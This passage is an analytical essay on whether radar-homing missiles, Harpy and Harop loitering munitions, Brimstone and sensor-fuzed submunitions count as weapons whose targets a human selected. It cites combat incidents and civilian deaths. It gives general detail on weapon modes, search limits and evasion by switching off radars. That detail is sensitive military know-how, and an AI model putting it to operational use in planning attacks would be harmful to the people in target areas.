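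Engineers have since tried three ways of keeping the missile on its intended target. The first was satellite navigation, which confines the missile to a small area around the radar's last known position. The Pentagon cancelled one version with this feature, the AGM-88D, before production. Raytheon offered another as an upgrade. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in a Utah test, the upgraded missile ignored a decoy emitter and destroyed the intended radar. Parsch says the Air Force apparently did not buy many of the upgrades.

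The AGM-88E Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM), which entered US service in 2012, combines satellite navigation with a small millimetre-wave radar that searches for the target in the last stage of flight. The missile can find a radar vehicle that has stopped transmitting, even if it has driven off. According to *AARGM*, a page from NAVAIR, the US Navy command that buys the missile, crews can also define zones where it may strike and zones it must avoid.

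The second sensor can help the missile hit the radar the crew chose, but it can also direct the missile at something else. Parsch says the sensor's recognition software allows the missile to hit the site's control vehicle instead of the radar. A crew may well want that, but the missile is then matching shapes or reflections near the site, and the signal the crew selected no longer distinguishes the target from a similar vehicle parked beside it. The zones are cruder but probably a more dependable safeguard, because the missile can avoid a school without having to identify it. They require only that the missile's position is measured accurately and that the crew has drawn the zone correctly.

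Outsiders can't easily judge how well these features work. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, recorded successful shots at a moving target at sea and an air-defence unit on land in 2015 tests. In a later report, DOT&E said the Navy had released new AARGM software in July 2017 without finishing operational testing or adequately fixing its performance and stability problems. The Navy has had years to fix these problems, but they are a reason not to assume that the missile performs as well as its listed features suggest.

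### Sofia, 1999

On the evening of 28 April 1999, a HARM fired by a NATO aircraft destroyed a house in a suburb of Sofia, Bulgaria. The house was empty and nobody was hurt. NATO spokesman Jamie Shea said in CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia* that a Yugoslav radar had locked on to the aircraft, which fired in self-defence, and that the missile strayed after the radar shut down. Analysts in the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* speculated that the Yugoslav crew had provoked the shot near the border and then switched off the radar on purpose.

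The pilot's choice of target is hard to fault, because the radar was hostile, transmitting and an immediate threat. If there was a human mistake, it was firing where a missile that lost its target could reach a country outside the war. Planners were better placed to prevent that than a pilot with seconds to respond.

The larger failure seems to have been the missile's. A HARM that had locked on should have continued to somewhere near the radar's position, but this one came down 30 to 40 miles inside Bulgaria. Either it never locked on or its navigation went badly wrong, and NATO's public statements at the time did not establish which. It also did not self-destruct. In June, the British government said that NATO had admitted to five missiles falling on Bulgaria in error, but did not give their types (Hansard, 1999). An AARGM crew could now set an avoidance zone over Bulgaria.

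### Najaf, 2003

On 24 March 2003, about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq, the radar of a US Patriot air-defence battery locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a HARM, which damaged the radar. US Central Command reported no casualties, and its spokesman told Fox News that "all parties involved executed according to their training".

The HARM worked as intended and hit the radar the pilot had selected. The mistake was about whose radar it was, and it began when the Patriot battery on the ground treated a friendly jet as a target. A Patriot had shot down a British Tornado the day before, killing both crew. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the F-16 pilot may have taken the Patriot for an Iraqi system, and that he "did the right thing". Coyle also expected investigators to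 examine the Patriot's automated mode, in which its radar may lock on without an operator's intervention.

The doctrine summary had warned of such confusion eight months earlier. It called for planners to give aircrews timely information about where friendly radars were and to restrict firing until crews had met set conditions. Neither measure helps much when a pilot believes a missile is about to hit. The shot hit the pilot's own side, although it would count as semi-autonomous on any reading of the US rule.

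### Recent use

The United States confirmed in August 2022 that it had given Ukraine anti-radiation missiles. General James Hecker, then head of US Air Forces in Europe, told Breaking Defense (2022) that contractors needed only a "couple of months" to fit HARMs to Ukraine's Soviet-designed MiG-29s and Su-27s, though not with all the functions available on an F-16. The War Zone inferred from a cockpit video released that August that Ukrainian pilots were probably using the pre-briefed mode, because technicians can load the missile on the ground and the old cockpit needs little modification.

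If that is right, someone chose the target or area before take-off, and the pilot may not have selected anything. In the simplest arrangement, the pilot could not change that choice in the air. The decision is then older than the 4.5 minutes of flight. Both armies also operate air-defence systems of Soviet design, so planners may not be able to tell Russian batteries from Ukrainian ones by radar type. They have to rely on the location they load and on knowing where their own radars are. Army Recognition interpreted footage from 2025 as showing a MiG-29 firing at a radar that had locked on to it, which would suggest that some Ukrainian pilots can now respond to what they detect in flight.

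Hecker said that Russian crews defeat the missile by turning off their radars, but that this gives Ukraine control of the local airspace for a while. American aircraft have used HARMs for the same purpose in the 2026 war with Iran. The Aviationist describes F-16s that carried a single HARM alongside guided bombs late in the campaign, in case a surviving radar came on.

A more troubling case occurred in Venezuela on 3 January 2026, when a missile hit a three-storey block of flats in Catia La Mar during the US raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro. Bellingcat (2026) identified the missile as an AGM-88, partly from a tail fin that no other missile uses. Rosa González, a resident in her late seventies, died that night. Her neighbour Tibisay Suárez, 80, died of her injuries in April, her family told Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties.

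The flats stood about 500 metres from a military store that had held Buk air-defence launchers. Bellingcat could not establish why the missile hit the building or whether the launchers were its target. US Navy aircraft in the region had been carrying AARGMs, but the remains did not show which version of the missile had hit the flats. An older HARM that had lost the radar's signal could well miss by 500 metres, but that would be a large miss for a missile flying by satellite navigation to the radar's last position. The crew may also have selected the wrong target. An AARGM can broadcast data for assessing its impact, so the Pentagon may know more, but it told Bellingcat only that an assessment was under way.

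### How far the label fits

The short flight gives the radar little time to move after the launching crew has selected it. A vehicle driving at 30 km/h for 4.5 minutes could be anywhere in about 16 square km, and a radar crew usually has to pack up before driving off. But a short flight doesn't prevent a shutdown, which takes only a moment, or correct a mistake about whose radar it is, which has already been made at launch. The advantage is also shrinking, because the AARGM-ER, an extended-range version whose entry into service had slipped to at least 2026, has about twice the range and so probably a longer flight.

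How well the semi-autonomous label fits depends largely on whether the radar was detected before launch. The label is fair when a crew fires at a radar that is transmitting, or takes a pre-briefed shot at a located radar whose position someone has recently confirmed. It fits badly when the crew fires at whatever radar of a given type may switch on, even though the missile and the flight time are the same.

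The Pentagon has presumably been treating those shots as semi-autonomous too, since it said in 2019 that no weapon had yet gone through the senior review. There are decent reasons to tolerate them, since few civilian objects transmit like an SA-6, the area is usually hostile, and the missile's search is over in minutes. But these reasons would justify attacking a class of target within limits, and they don't show that someone selected the target.

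A pilot could fire Britain's Air-Launched Anti-Radiation Missile (ALARM) from low altitude before any radar had been switched on or detected. According to Armada International's *Suppressive Fire*, the missile climbed to 40,000 feet, shut off its motor and sank slowly under a parachute, which gave its seeker more time to pick up a radar below. Armada International's *When they sounded the ALARM* adds that crews could use it to keep radars silent along the route of a strike. The Israeli Harpy has wings and an engine instead of a parachute, and can wait in the air for hours.

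## The Harpy, which waits for a radar to switch on

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds the Harpy, a small expendable aircraft that circles over an area until it detects a radar of a type stored in its memory, and then dives into it. A HARM does much the same job, but a Harpy flies for hours instead of minutes. The people who launch a Harpy therefore don't need to know of any particular radar. IAI advertises that forces can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

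According to SIPRI, Israel developed the Harpy from its experience in the 1982 Lebanon war, when its forces had great success against air defences by combining decoy drones with anti-radiation missiles. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) claims over 40 years of operational experience. That seems too long, since Just Security dates the capability to the early 1990s. Scharre's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014) lists Turkey, South Korea, India and China as buyers. China had reportedly also copied the weapon.

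### From launch to attack

Crews fire the Harpy from a canister on a truck or ship. Before launch, they load the area where it may attack and the radio frequencies it should look for. It flies to the area by satellite navigation or along a stored route, then switches on its seeker and circles. If it detects a matching signal, it homes in on the source and dives, steeply if necessary, with an explosive warhead. Crews can also rank the targets in advance. According to SIPRI, the Harpy searches first for the radars at the top of its list and moves on to secondary ones if it can't find them.

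Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, report that if the radar shuts down, the Harpy breaks off its dive and goes back to circling, whereas a HARM keeps flying towards the place where it last detected the signal. Breaking off the dive is a safeguard, because it stops the Harpy from diving on an approximate position with no signal to guide it. But it also makes the target uncertain again, because the first radar may stay silent and the next one to transmit may be a different radar several kilometres away.

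Air-defence crews can wait out a HARM by switching off their radars for a few minutes, but with a Harpy overhead they may have to keep them off for hours.

Writers disagree about how many hours the Harpy can stay in the air, partly because they use one name for several versions. In 2016 IAI showed an upgrade, the Harpy NG (Next Generation), with a better airframe and a seeker that covers more frequencies. The Harop is a separate, larger weapon with a camera, though FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* describes it as an improved Harpy. IAI's current endurance figure for the Harop comes from another brochure, *HAROP* (2025).

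| Version | Endurance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 2.5 hours | Brookings |
| Harpy | At least 2.7 hours | Scharre and Horowitz |
| Harpy | 9 hours | Watts and Bode, from IAI's website |
| Harpy NG | 9 hours | SIPRI |
| Harop | 6 hours | FlightGlobal |
| Harop | 9 hours | IAI |

Scharre and Horowitz calculated their figure by dividing a range of 500 km by a top speed of 185 km/h, so it is a minimum that a slower-flying Harpy might exceed. The most likely explanation for the rest of the gap is that the lower figures describe the original Harpy and the nine-hour figure describes the NG, which IAI now seems to sell simply as the Harpy. Even two and a half hours is 33 times as long as a HARM's flight, and nine hours is 120 times as long.

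### Whether choosing a class and an area is selecting a target

Before a Harpy is launched, people choose the types of emitter it will attack, the area it will search and the time of launch. Its fuel limits how long it can search. Federico Borsari, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues from this that the Harpy is not fully autonomous, as others have claimed it is. He accepts that every stage of its flight is automated. But he considers its behaviour predictable, because it cannot learn or change its own rules and attacks only within an area and a frequency range that a person has set. On this view, the Harpy carries out a selection that people have already made.

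Scharre considers the Harpy autonomous. He writes that the person who launches it believes there are enemy radars somewhere in the area but does not direct it against any particular radar, or even a particular group of them.

Suppose an area contains five radars of a listed type and someone sends one Harpy. It will probably hit whichever of them transmits first within range of its seeker. Borsari is right that the weapon is predictable about kinds of target, but the operator can't predict which radar it will hit and may not know that there are five. Selecting a target normally means picking out an individual one, and if anyone does that here, it is the crew that switches the radar on. Brookings likens loitering munitions of this sort to airborne mines, and few people would say that a soldier who lays a mine has selected whoever later steps on it.

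Very few weapons would count as "autonomous" under Borsari's standard, either. He finds no evidence that anyone has used a fully autonomous, self-learning weapon in battle. Scharre had already objected to definitions of this kind in 2014, arguing that nobody can say how complex a machine must be before it counts as deciding, and that simple machines can cause serious trouble. His example was the Patriot, which most people would call merely automated, and its friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003.

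Scharre puts the key difference between a Harpy and a HARM in the weapon's intended use and "the decision in the mind of the human operator". He does not say so, but if the operator's decision matters that much, whether a human has selected a Harpy's target depends on how the crew uses it. A crew that sends one to a small area around a single battery, which a drone photographed an hour earlier, has selected an individual target and is using the Harpy as a slow HARM. Likewise, a crew that fires a HARM blind, in case a radar comes on, is using it as a very short-lived Harpy.

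Scharre and Horowitz once suggested replacing "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" with "human-targeted" and "self-targeted". Those terms are clearer, and they would be clearer still if they described particular attacks instead of whole types of weapon.

The US rule supports Scharre's view, at least for the use that IAI advertises. Under the Department of Defense definitions, a class or type of target is not a specific target group, so an operator who has chosen "any radar of these types in this area" has not selected a target. The single-battery case is less clear, but the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, so a US lawyer would probably class the Harpy as autonomous there too. *Just Security* calls the Harpy only "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, which may be more cautious than the 2023 text requires.

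IAI's brochure calls the Harpy both "fully autonomous" and "Fire and Forget". The second phrase could mislead a reader of the US directive, which lists fire-and-forget munitions as semi-autonomous only if procedures keep unselected targets out of the acquisition basket. If a Harpy searches a wide area for hours, no procedure can do that unless someone has already selected every matching radar in the area.

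One argument for still calling the Harpy semi-autonomous is that, as Borsari writes, people are "in or on" the decision-making loop when a weapon searches for a narrow set of targets, because they can change its rules or build in a way to abort the mission. This would be persuasive for a weapon with a data link, but setting the rules for an attack doesn't mean a person can stop it once it is under way.

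Another argument for classing the Harpy as semi-autonomous is that it resembles an anti-radiation missile, which the Pentagon puts in that category. SIPRI notes the resemblance but still describes the Harpy as operating "in complete autonomy". The resemblance could equally be a reason to doubt that blind HARM shots are semi-autonomous.

The last reason is the strongest, though it applies to only some Harpys. Watts and Bode record that IAI developed a data link that lets an operator designate the target from a distance. A Harpy used this way is semi-autonomous in the ordinary sense. Some of the disagreement may also come from confusing the Harpy with the Harop, which people sometimes call the "Harpy 2".

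Scharre knew of one other weapon in service in 2014 that selected its own targets and used lethal force with nobody supervising. This was the PMK-2, an encapsulated torpedo mine that Russia and China had. Like the US Navy's retired CAPTOR, it opens a capsule and releases a homing torpedo instead of exploding where it lies.

Scharre and Horowitz consider these mines closer to loitering munitions than to ordinary mines, which seems right. In both cases people choose an area and a class of target, and the individual target is whichever member of that class turns up. The mine stays where its crew put it, so they know roughly where an attack would happen, but it can wait far longer than any aircraft. If choosing a class and an area were enough to select a target, both weapons would be semi-autonomous. Of the two, only the Harpy counts as autonomous under the US directive, because the directive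 doesn't cover mines.

### What stands beside the radar

A radar signal carries no information about the building under the antenna or the people next to it. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that nobody supervises a radar-homing missile after launch, and that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital. He was talking about ordinary semi-autonomous missiles, and he meant that armed forces have accepted this risk since the 1980s. The same risk applies to the Harpy, and conditions around the radar can change during the hours it waits.

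Defenders of the Harpy can reply that military radars are an unusually narrow class of target. Borsari lists suppressing air defences among the tasks where military targets are easier to tell from civilian ones and the risk to bystanders is limited, though he allows that a Harpy could still cause collateral damage. Planners can also study the area first and keep the search away from towns. The warhead is also fairly small. SIPRI puts the payload of the larger loitering munitions at up to 32 kg, so most of the danger is to people close to the radar.

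This is a good answer to the worry that a Harpy will attack something that isn't a radar, but a weaker one to the worry about bystanders, because air-defence crews move their radars and may park one beside a clinic after the planners have finished their study. The planners' information about the area also goes out of date. When a pilot fires a HARM at a radar, the pilot's knowledge of the surroundings ages by at most a few minutes before impact. A Harpy can fly for nine hours. Someone who launches one over a factory district at midnight may be right that the district is empty, but the weapon may find its radar at eight in the morning, when the day shift is arriving. In that time a ceasefire could also begin, or friendly troops could bring up a radar of the same type.

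A tight time limit on the search would deal with much of this, but it would also make the Harpy less effective, since the weapon is useful largely because air-defence crews can't outwait it.

### The Harop's operator

Many newer loitering munitions require an operator to approve each attack. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, attributes this requirement in *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) to uncertainty about when and where the weapon will strike in places full of civilians and civilian objects.

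The Harop, which IAI unveiled in 2009, is the best-known case. It flies by itself to a holding area, and an operator then directs it to the target area, watches its camera feed and chooses a target. FlightGlobal reports that a satellite link lets the operator select targets throughout the flight. According to SIPRI, the operator can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact and send the weapon back to circling.

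IAI says the purpose of keeping a person in the attack is "avoiding collateral damage." Scharre thinks armed forces also have practical reasons to keep one there, because an operator makes an expensive weapon less likely to be wasted or to hit friendly troops or civilians.

But the change in targets probably mattered at least as much. IAI sells the Harop for use against command posts, supply depots and tanks as well as air defences. A supply depot emits no distinctive radio signal, so somebody has to look at it. Consistent with this explanation, SIPRI found that forces seemed to reserve fully autonomous modes for attacks on air defences and preferred to have an operator for targets such as armoured vehicles. So IAI seems to have added the operator mainly because a camera picture is harder to interpret than a radar signal. The Harop is therefore weak evidence that anyone had lost confidence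 in the Harpy, which IAI still sells.

The Harop may not always need its operator. SIPRI said in 2017 that it also had a fully autonomous mode. Watts and Bode list only cameras among its sensors, but they also cite analysts who say it can home on radars without human help. The 2025 brochure mentions a camera seeker and a human in the loop, but no radar seeker. If the autonomous mode exists, the Harop would not qualify as purely semi-autonomous under the 2023 US rule, however its owners chose to use it.

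The operator also depends on the link. IAI says the Harop is immune to jamming of satellite navigation, which helps it stay on course but does not protect the video. Scharre pointed out in 2014 that an armed force that expects to lose its links must either limit its weapons to targets people have already selected or let them search for and attack targets on their own.

The Mini Harpy, a later weapon from 2019, has both a radar seeker and a camera, and IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) calls it the only loitering munition that does. Watts and Bode explain that when the seeker picks up a signal, it can cue the camera so that an operator can inspect the site and approve the attack. The camera can still find the radar after it stops transmitting, so the operator doesn't have to decide during the few seconds when a careful crew is transmitting. This answers the objection about schools and hospitals fairly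 directly, provided that the link to the operator works and somebody uses it. IAI's website offers the Mini Harpy in both "Fully Autonomous" and man-in-the-loop form.

### Why so few states copied the Harpy

In 2014 Scharre found it curious that the Harpy was the only weapon of its kind in use, since the technology was decades old and not very sophisticated. By comparison, many countries had built active protection systems, which shoot down rockets fired at a tank. He asked why, if armed forces were eager for simple autonomous weapons, they had not built more of them.

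He answered in part that such weapons are less useful than they sound. US Navy officers told him that the service had retired an anti-ship missile that searched for targets in the 1990s because ships had no good way of knowing where to fire it. He also argued that commanders want to keep control because they face the consequences when a weapon hits the wrong thing.

SIPRI's history gives this some support. Germany, Britain and the United States began work on similar weapons in the early 1990s and cancelled them. Cost and technical problems contributed, but SIPRI also considers the controversy over autonomous targeting a key reason. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times. The United States had also developed Tacit Rainbow, a loitering anti-radar weapon like the Harpy, but never deployed it.

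The point about not knowing where to fire seems stronger for ships than for radars, because a fleet can be anywhere in a large stretch of ocean, while air defences usually stay near whatever they are defending. The gap may have more to do with the available alternatives. Rich air forces already had aircraft that carried HARMs, and other states could buy the Harpy from Israel. Few countries made such a weapon, but at least five, including Israel, owned one, which makes a general reluctance to use them seem less likely.

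The field has grown slowly since. In 2017 SIPRI counted four operational loitering munitions that could find and attack targets on their own. All were Israeli, and all except the original Harpy could also work with an operator. Taiwan put the Chien Hsiang into production in 2019 and planned to have 104 of them by 2025. It reportedly has an endurance of five hours and a range of 1,000 km. Watts and Bode cite a description of it as a near-copy of the Harpy, but officials at the institute that developed it call the likeness "coincidental". The German army tested the Harop together with a reconnaissance drone, then decided not to buy it.

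Most of the growth in loitering munitions has been in weapons with cameras and operators. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the 2023 report that accompanies Watts and Bode's catalogue, concludes that many of these do not fit neatly into the autonomous class, because people rather than sensors trigger the use of force. It distinguishes them from the Harpy. But it argues that automation already appears to have reduced the quality of control operators have over particular attacks, even where their approval is still required.

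### Use in combat

IAI claims "unmatched mission success in combat" in its brochures for both the Harpy and the Harop, without naming a war. Most of the attacks that outsiders have been able to attribute to either weapon were made with the Harop.

Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. SIPRI lists six targets, including artillery, air defences, a runway and a bus full of volunteers, and says that operators reportedly controlled the attacks. An Armenian defence spokesman said the strike on the bus killed seven people. A bus has no air-defence radar, so a Harpy could not have found it. Putting a person in control of the attack allowed many more kinds of target, which people can overlook when they discuss an operator purely as a restraint.

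In the 2020 war, Azerbaijan used the Harop to destroy Armenian air defences, and an adviser to its government called the weapon very effective. According to Brookings, the loss of those defences exposed Armenian tanks and other heavy equipment to attack. IAI had designed the Harpy to destroy air defences too, but Watts and Bode do not list Azerbaijan among its users and record no combat use of it.

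The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a less clear case. Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Indian Harops. India's defence ministry said its forces had attacked air-defence radars in several places and put a system at Lahore out of action, but it did not name the weapon. Indian press reports credited both the Harop and the Harpy, and India owns both. A destroyed radar would look much the same either way, but an operator could have looked at the Lahore site before the attack if the weapon was a Harop, while quite possibly nobody did if it was a Harpy.

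## Anti-armour weapons that search for vehicles

A tank gives off no signal as distinctive as a radar's, so a weapon that searches for tanks has to recognise them by shape, size or heat, and a battlefield has many other large, warm metal objects. NATO countries worked hard on this problem in the 1980s, when they faced tens of thousands of Soviet armoured vehicles. According to Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, they wanted weapons that could destroy hundreds of these vehicles an hour. Pilots could not aim at that many one by one, so designers had a person choose a formation or area and let the weapon choose the vehicle.

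### Brimstone and its search limits

Brimstone is a British missile, 1.8 metres long, that entered service with the Royal Air Force (RAF) in March 2005. The RAF wanted to replace a cluster bomb that took its crews too close to enemy air defences. According to Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, Brimstone won the contract in 1996 because a crew could fire it from a distance and turn away. Its radar seeker works at 94 GHz, a frequency high enough to produce a fairly detailed image. Software compares the image with a library of targets to tell a tank from a truck, a building or a tree.

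A pilot who can see the target may select it with the aircraft's sight. If the target is out of view, the crew programs a search. According to *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by an RAF squadron leader, the crew enters the target's position, the points where the missile starts and stops searching, the point where it destroys itself, and a mode of attack. The missile does not search for targets before the start point, so it can fly safely over friendly tanks.

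In effect, the crew sets the boundaries of the acquisition basket, and the missile searches only within them. This limit is firmer than the procedures the US rule relies on, because it still works if someone forgets the procedure, provided the coordinates are right.

The missile's flight time adds little uncertainty about the target's position. Defense Media Network gives the early missile a range of 12 km. At the speed of sound, it would cover that distance in about 35 seconds, and in that time a tank driving at 30 km/h would move about 300 metres. The age of the coordinates at launch probably matters much more.

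Mulholland describes three modes of attack. In a point attack, all the missiles search the same area. In a column attack, the crew fires three or six missiles at a line of vehicles, and each missile takes a different place in the line. In an area attack, between three and twelve missiles search separate patches of ground around the original target point.

A column attack on vehicles that someone has just seen fits the US idea of a specific target group quite well, since the numbering only divides the group among the missiles. An area attack may also fit if a drone has found a tank company there. If the crew only expects tanks to be in the area, they have chosen a class of target and an area. The missile's settings are the same whether the tanks have been found or are only expected.

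In the RAF's 2005 trials, 21 of 22 missiles hit. Think Defence gives a slightly different count, 30 of 31, and adds that weapons usually do worse in combat than on a range. Every vehicle in the search area was presumably a target, so the trials measured how reliably the missile found a vehicle but showed little about whether it would avoid hitting the wrong one.

### Why Britain added a laser

British forces in Iraq and Afghanistan fought people who drove pickup trucks. Defense Media Network points out that a school bus full of children has much the same radar signature as a pickup full of insurgents, and the rules of engagement required a person to watch the target until impact. FlightGlobal also reported that the radar seeker was incompatible with those rules.

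In 2007 Britain ordered an urgent modification to add a second seeker, which homes on laser light reflected from whatever the aircrew or a soldier on the ground is marking. The dual-mode missile entered service in December 2008. A minister later put its development cost at about £10 million, compared with £370 million for the original.

The radar worked as designed and could separate tanks from trucks. But a fighter's pickup and a farmer's may be the same model, and a sharper radar image would not tell them apart, because the difference lies in who is driving and why. Besides identification, the RAF wanted laser guidance because it lacked a small guided weapon for buildings and other targets without armour, which a laser can mark.

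MBDA's *BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) lists three settings for the current missile: laser alone, laser and radar together for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, and fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once. In the combined setting, a person marks one vehicle with a laser and the radar then tracks it. CSIS describes a 2013 test in which a Brimstone 2 used laser guidance to acquire a vehicle moving at 70 mph, then switched to radar for the final approach. The combined setting preserves the person's choice about as well as lock-on before launch does, because the radar starts from one marked object instead of an entry in a library.

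The laser also made the missile useful in towns. In July 2011 an RAF crew in Libya used one dual-mode Brimstone to destroy a T-55 tank hidden in an alley, without damaging the buildings around it.

Britain has cleared the newest version, Brimstone 3, for the Protector drone, but its use on the Typhoon fighter has been delayed until 2027, according to UA.News' *Zastosowanie pocisku Brimstone 3 na myśliwcach Typhoon odłożono do 2027 roku*. A drone can watch a vehicle for hours before anyone fires, which should make it easier to select that particular vehicle.

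### Sebha and Ukraine

Britain kept the radar-only mode and first used it in combat on 15 September 2011, near Sebha in southern Libya. NATO had located a large concentration of Colonel Gaddafi's armoured vehicles there after reports that his troops were shelling civilians. Tornado jets fired about two dozen Brimstones, each meant for a separate vehicle, according to *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, a British government news story. Think Defence puts the number at 22, including 12 from one aircraft.

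The selection looks sound, because someone had found a real group before the aircraft fired. The results are harder to judge. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, and the government thought the missiles had probably destroyed or badly damaged others. That is plausible with such a small warhead, but about 14 missiles still have no publicly known result. Some may have hit vehicles that did not burn, hit the same vehicle twice, or found no target and self-destructed.

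MBDA's success rate of more than 98% in Afghanistan and Libya is inconclusive here because it was for the dual-mode missile, and the company seems to have given the figure at a London arms fair the day before the Sebha attack. CSIS notes that there were no reports of collateral damage at Sebha, which is somewhat reassuring, but the town is 400 miles south of Tripoli and outsiders would have found it hard to check.

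Britain began sending Brimstones to Ukraine in spring 2022. The Armourer's Bench, a website about weapons, identified remains from that May as parts of the first version, some made in 2001. Ukrainian troops fired the missiles from a rack inside a commercial van. A crew in a van is unlikely to see a target several kilometres away, so the crews probably used the programmed search.

In the newspaper interview *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the London think tank RUSI, said that operators assign the missile a "target grid" and it finds and destroys tanks or other vehicles there. He considered it the closest thing to a fully autonomous weapon used in the war up to that point.

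Bronk added that the missiles communicate with each other to avoid hitting the same target. This is doubtful for the first version, since Mulholland's 2006 briefing listed a data link among future improvements. Army Technology, a trade website, says the missiles avoid duplicate hits through software in each missile and through the launch system, which can assign each missile a numbered place among the valid targets. If that is right, the missiles follow a plan made before launch and cannot receive changes to it.

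Whether a Ukrainian crew has selected a target depends on what they know about the grid. Footage from 17 May 2022, which the Ukrainian side said showed Brimstones hitting two tanks in quick succession behind Russian lines, suggests that someone knew where to fire. The missile is also expensive. Britain spent an estimated £18.7 million on the 230 Brimstones it fired in Iraq and Syria up to September 2016, about £81,000 each, and few commanders would spend that on a grid that might be empty. But in 2022 The Armourer's Bench wrote that outsiders did not yet know how Ukraine was using the missile.

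Britain gave Ukraine a weapon whose radar-only mode it had ruled out for its own forces in Afghanistan. The different battlefields help reconcile these decisions, because near a front line held by Russian armoured units, a tank-shaped object is very likely to be a tank and almost certainly belongs to one of the two armies. Britain later sent the dual-mode Brimstone 2 as well.

### Submunitions that each choose a vehicle

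Work uses the term "two-stage" for weapons that consist of a carrier, either a bomb or a missile, and its submunitions. An operator selects a concentration of vehicles. The carrier guides itself to a point above them and releases the submunitions, each of which finds and attacks one vehicle.

His main example is the US Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb also known as the CBU-105, which American forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It carries ten canisters, each holding four submunitions called skeets. A skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to search for an armoured vehicle, then explodes above it and drives a jet of metal down through the roof, where armour is usually thin.

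Work writes that, under the best conditions, one bomb can attack vehicles in an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, which is about 17 acres (seven hectares). He adds that a higher release extends this to 15 acres, but that is slightly smaller, so one of his figures must be wrong. Either area is small enough for a pilot or a drone operator to look over just before the release.

The US Army planned a weapon with a much longer range, an ATACMS missile that would carry six BAT (Brilliant Anti-Armor Technology) submunitions up to 190 miles, but never fielded it. The missile would have taken several minutes to arrive. By the earlier search-area calculation, a tank moving at 30 km/h could be anywhere within 20 square km after five minutes. BAT therefore needed to search a wider area than a skeet, and its operators would have relied on someone else to report where the column was.

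Two European artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, apply the idea on a smaller scale. Each releases two submunitions that spin as they fall, so their sensors sweep the ground. Think Defence describes a similar mechanism in Damocles, an Anglo-German design from the 1980s. Each submunition descended by parachute while its infrared sensor turned, and fired at the top of any vehicle that came into view.

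There is a good case that a person has selected the targets in such an attack. A commander who wants a tank company destroyed has no reason to care which skeet hits which tank. Gunners who fire ordinary shells at the same company don't choose individual tanks either, and their shells are more likely than skeets to hit whatever is between the tanks.

However, this argument covers only the vehicles in the group. The operator selects tanks that someone has seen, but the skeets respond to anything that matches in the seven hectares beneath them, which may include objects the operator did not select.

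Saudi Arabia's use of the CBU-105 in Yemen shows how much the weapon's effects depend on where a pilot releases it. The World's *My neighbor made cluster bomb used Yemen* (2015) quoted a Saudi military spokesman as saying his forces had used the bomb "only against armored vehicles", but also cited repeated evidence of its use in inhabited areas. US export terms forbid using such weapons where civilians are known to be present. Eurasia Review's *Yemen* reported that an attack injured a woman and two children in their homes.

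The United States says that fewer than 1% of the skeets fail to explode. But Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2016) documents at least three attacks, in 2015 and 2016, after which investigators found several canisters with skeets still attached or unexploded. A skeet that never leaves its canister lands with it before starting to search for a vehicle, so even good sensors do not make it safer for people living there.

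### The cluster-munition exemption

States have already written one treaty rule about weapons of this kind. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which they adopted in 2008, bans munitions that disperse or release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each. It exempts some that pick out individual targets. *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010), a page on the British government's legislation site, reproduces the conditions:

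- the munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object"
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature

A munition that fails any one of the five conditions is still a cluster munition, as the Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* explains. The CBU-105 has self-destruct and self-deactivation features, but it fails the first condition because it carries 40 skeets. SMArt 155 and BONUS carry two submunitions each and qualify for the exemption.

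The limit of ten applies to each munition, not to each attack. Brimstone falls outside the definition because it has a single warhead and releases no submunitions, even though one Tornado at Sebha fired 12 of them at a group of vehicles. Five BONUS shells, with two submunitions each, would put ten submunitions over the same field.

The treaty's third condition requires the submunition to detect and engage the object, but it does not require the operator or anyone else to have selected that object or known that it was there. The condition also presupposes that what the submunition finds is a target. Canada's version, in the *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014), refers to "a target that is a single object", which rules out attacks on areas but provides no way to establish that the object is military.

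This makes sense because the drafters wanted to prevent indiscriminate effects over an area and to stop unexploded submunitions from killing people after the fighting. A submunition that attacks one vehicle, or destroys itself if it finds none, is a large improvement on hundreds of bomblets scattered over a field. The drafters could leave the choice of target to the general law of war, which still requires whoever fires an exempt munition to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

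One treaty therefore encourages an ability that many states want another treaty to restrict. The exemption does not show that states have approved of machines selecting targets, because they were addressing a different danger. It still matters, because they did agree that a weapon's ability to single out an object can reduce harm.

None of the exemption's five conditions limits how far or how long a submunition may search, which makes the exemption a weak test of human control. SMArt 155 and BONUS search a small patch of ground for seconds, but those limits come from their design. A submunition with wings and an engine could search for half an hour and still meet every condition.

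### LOCAAS

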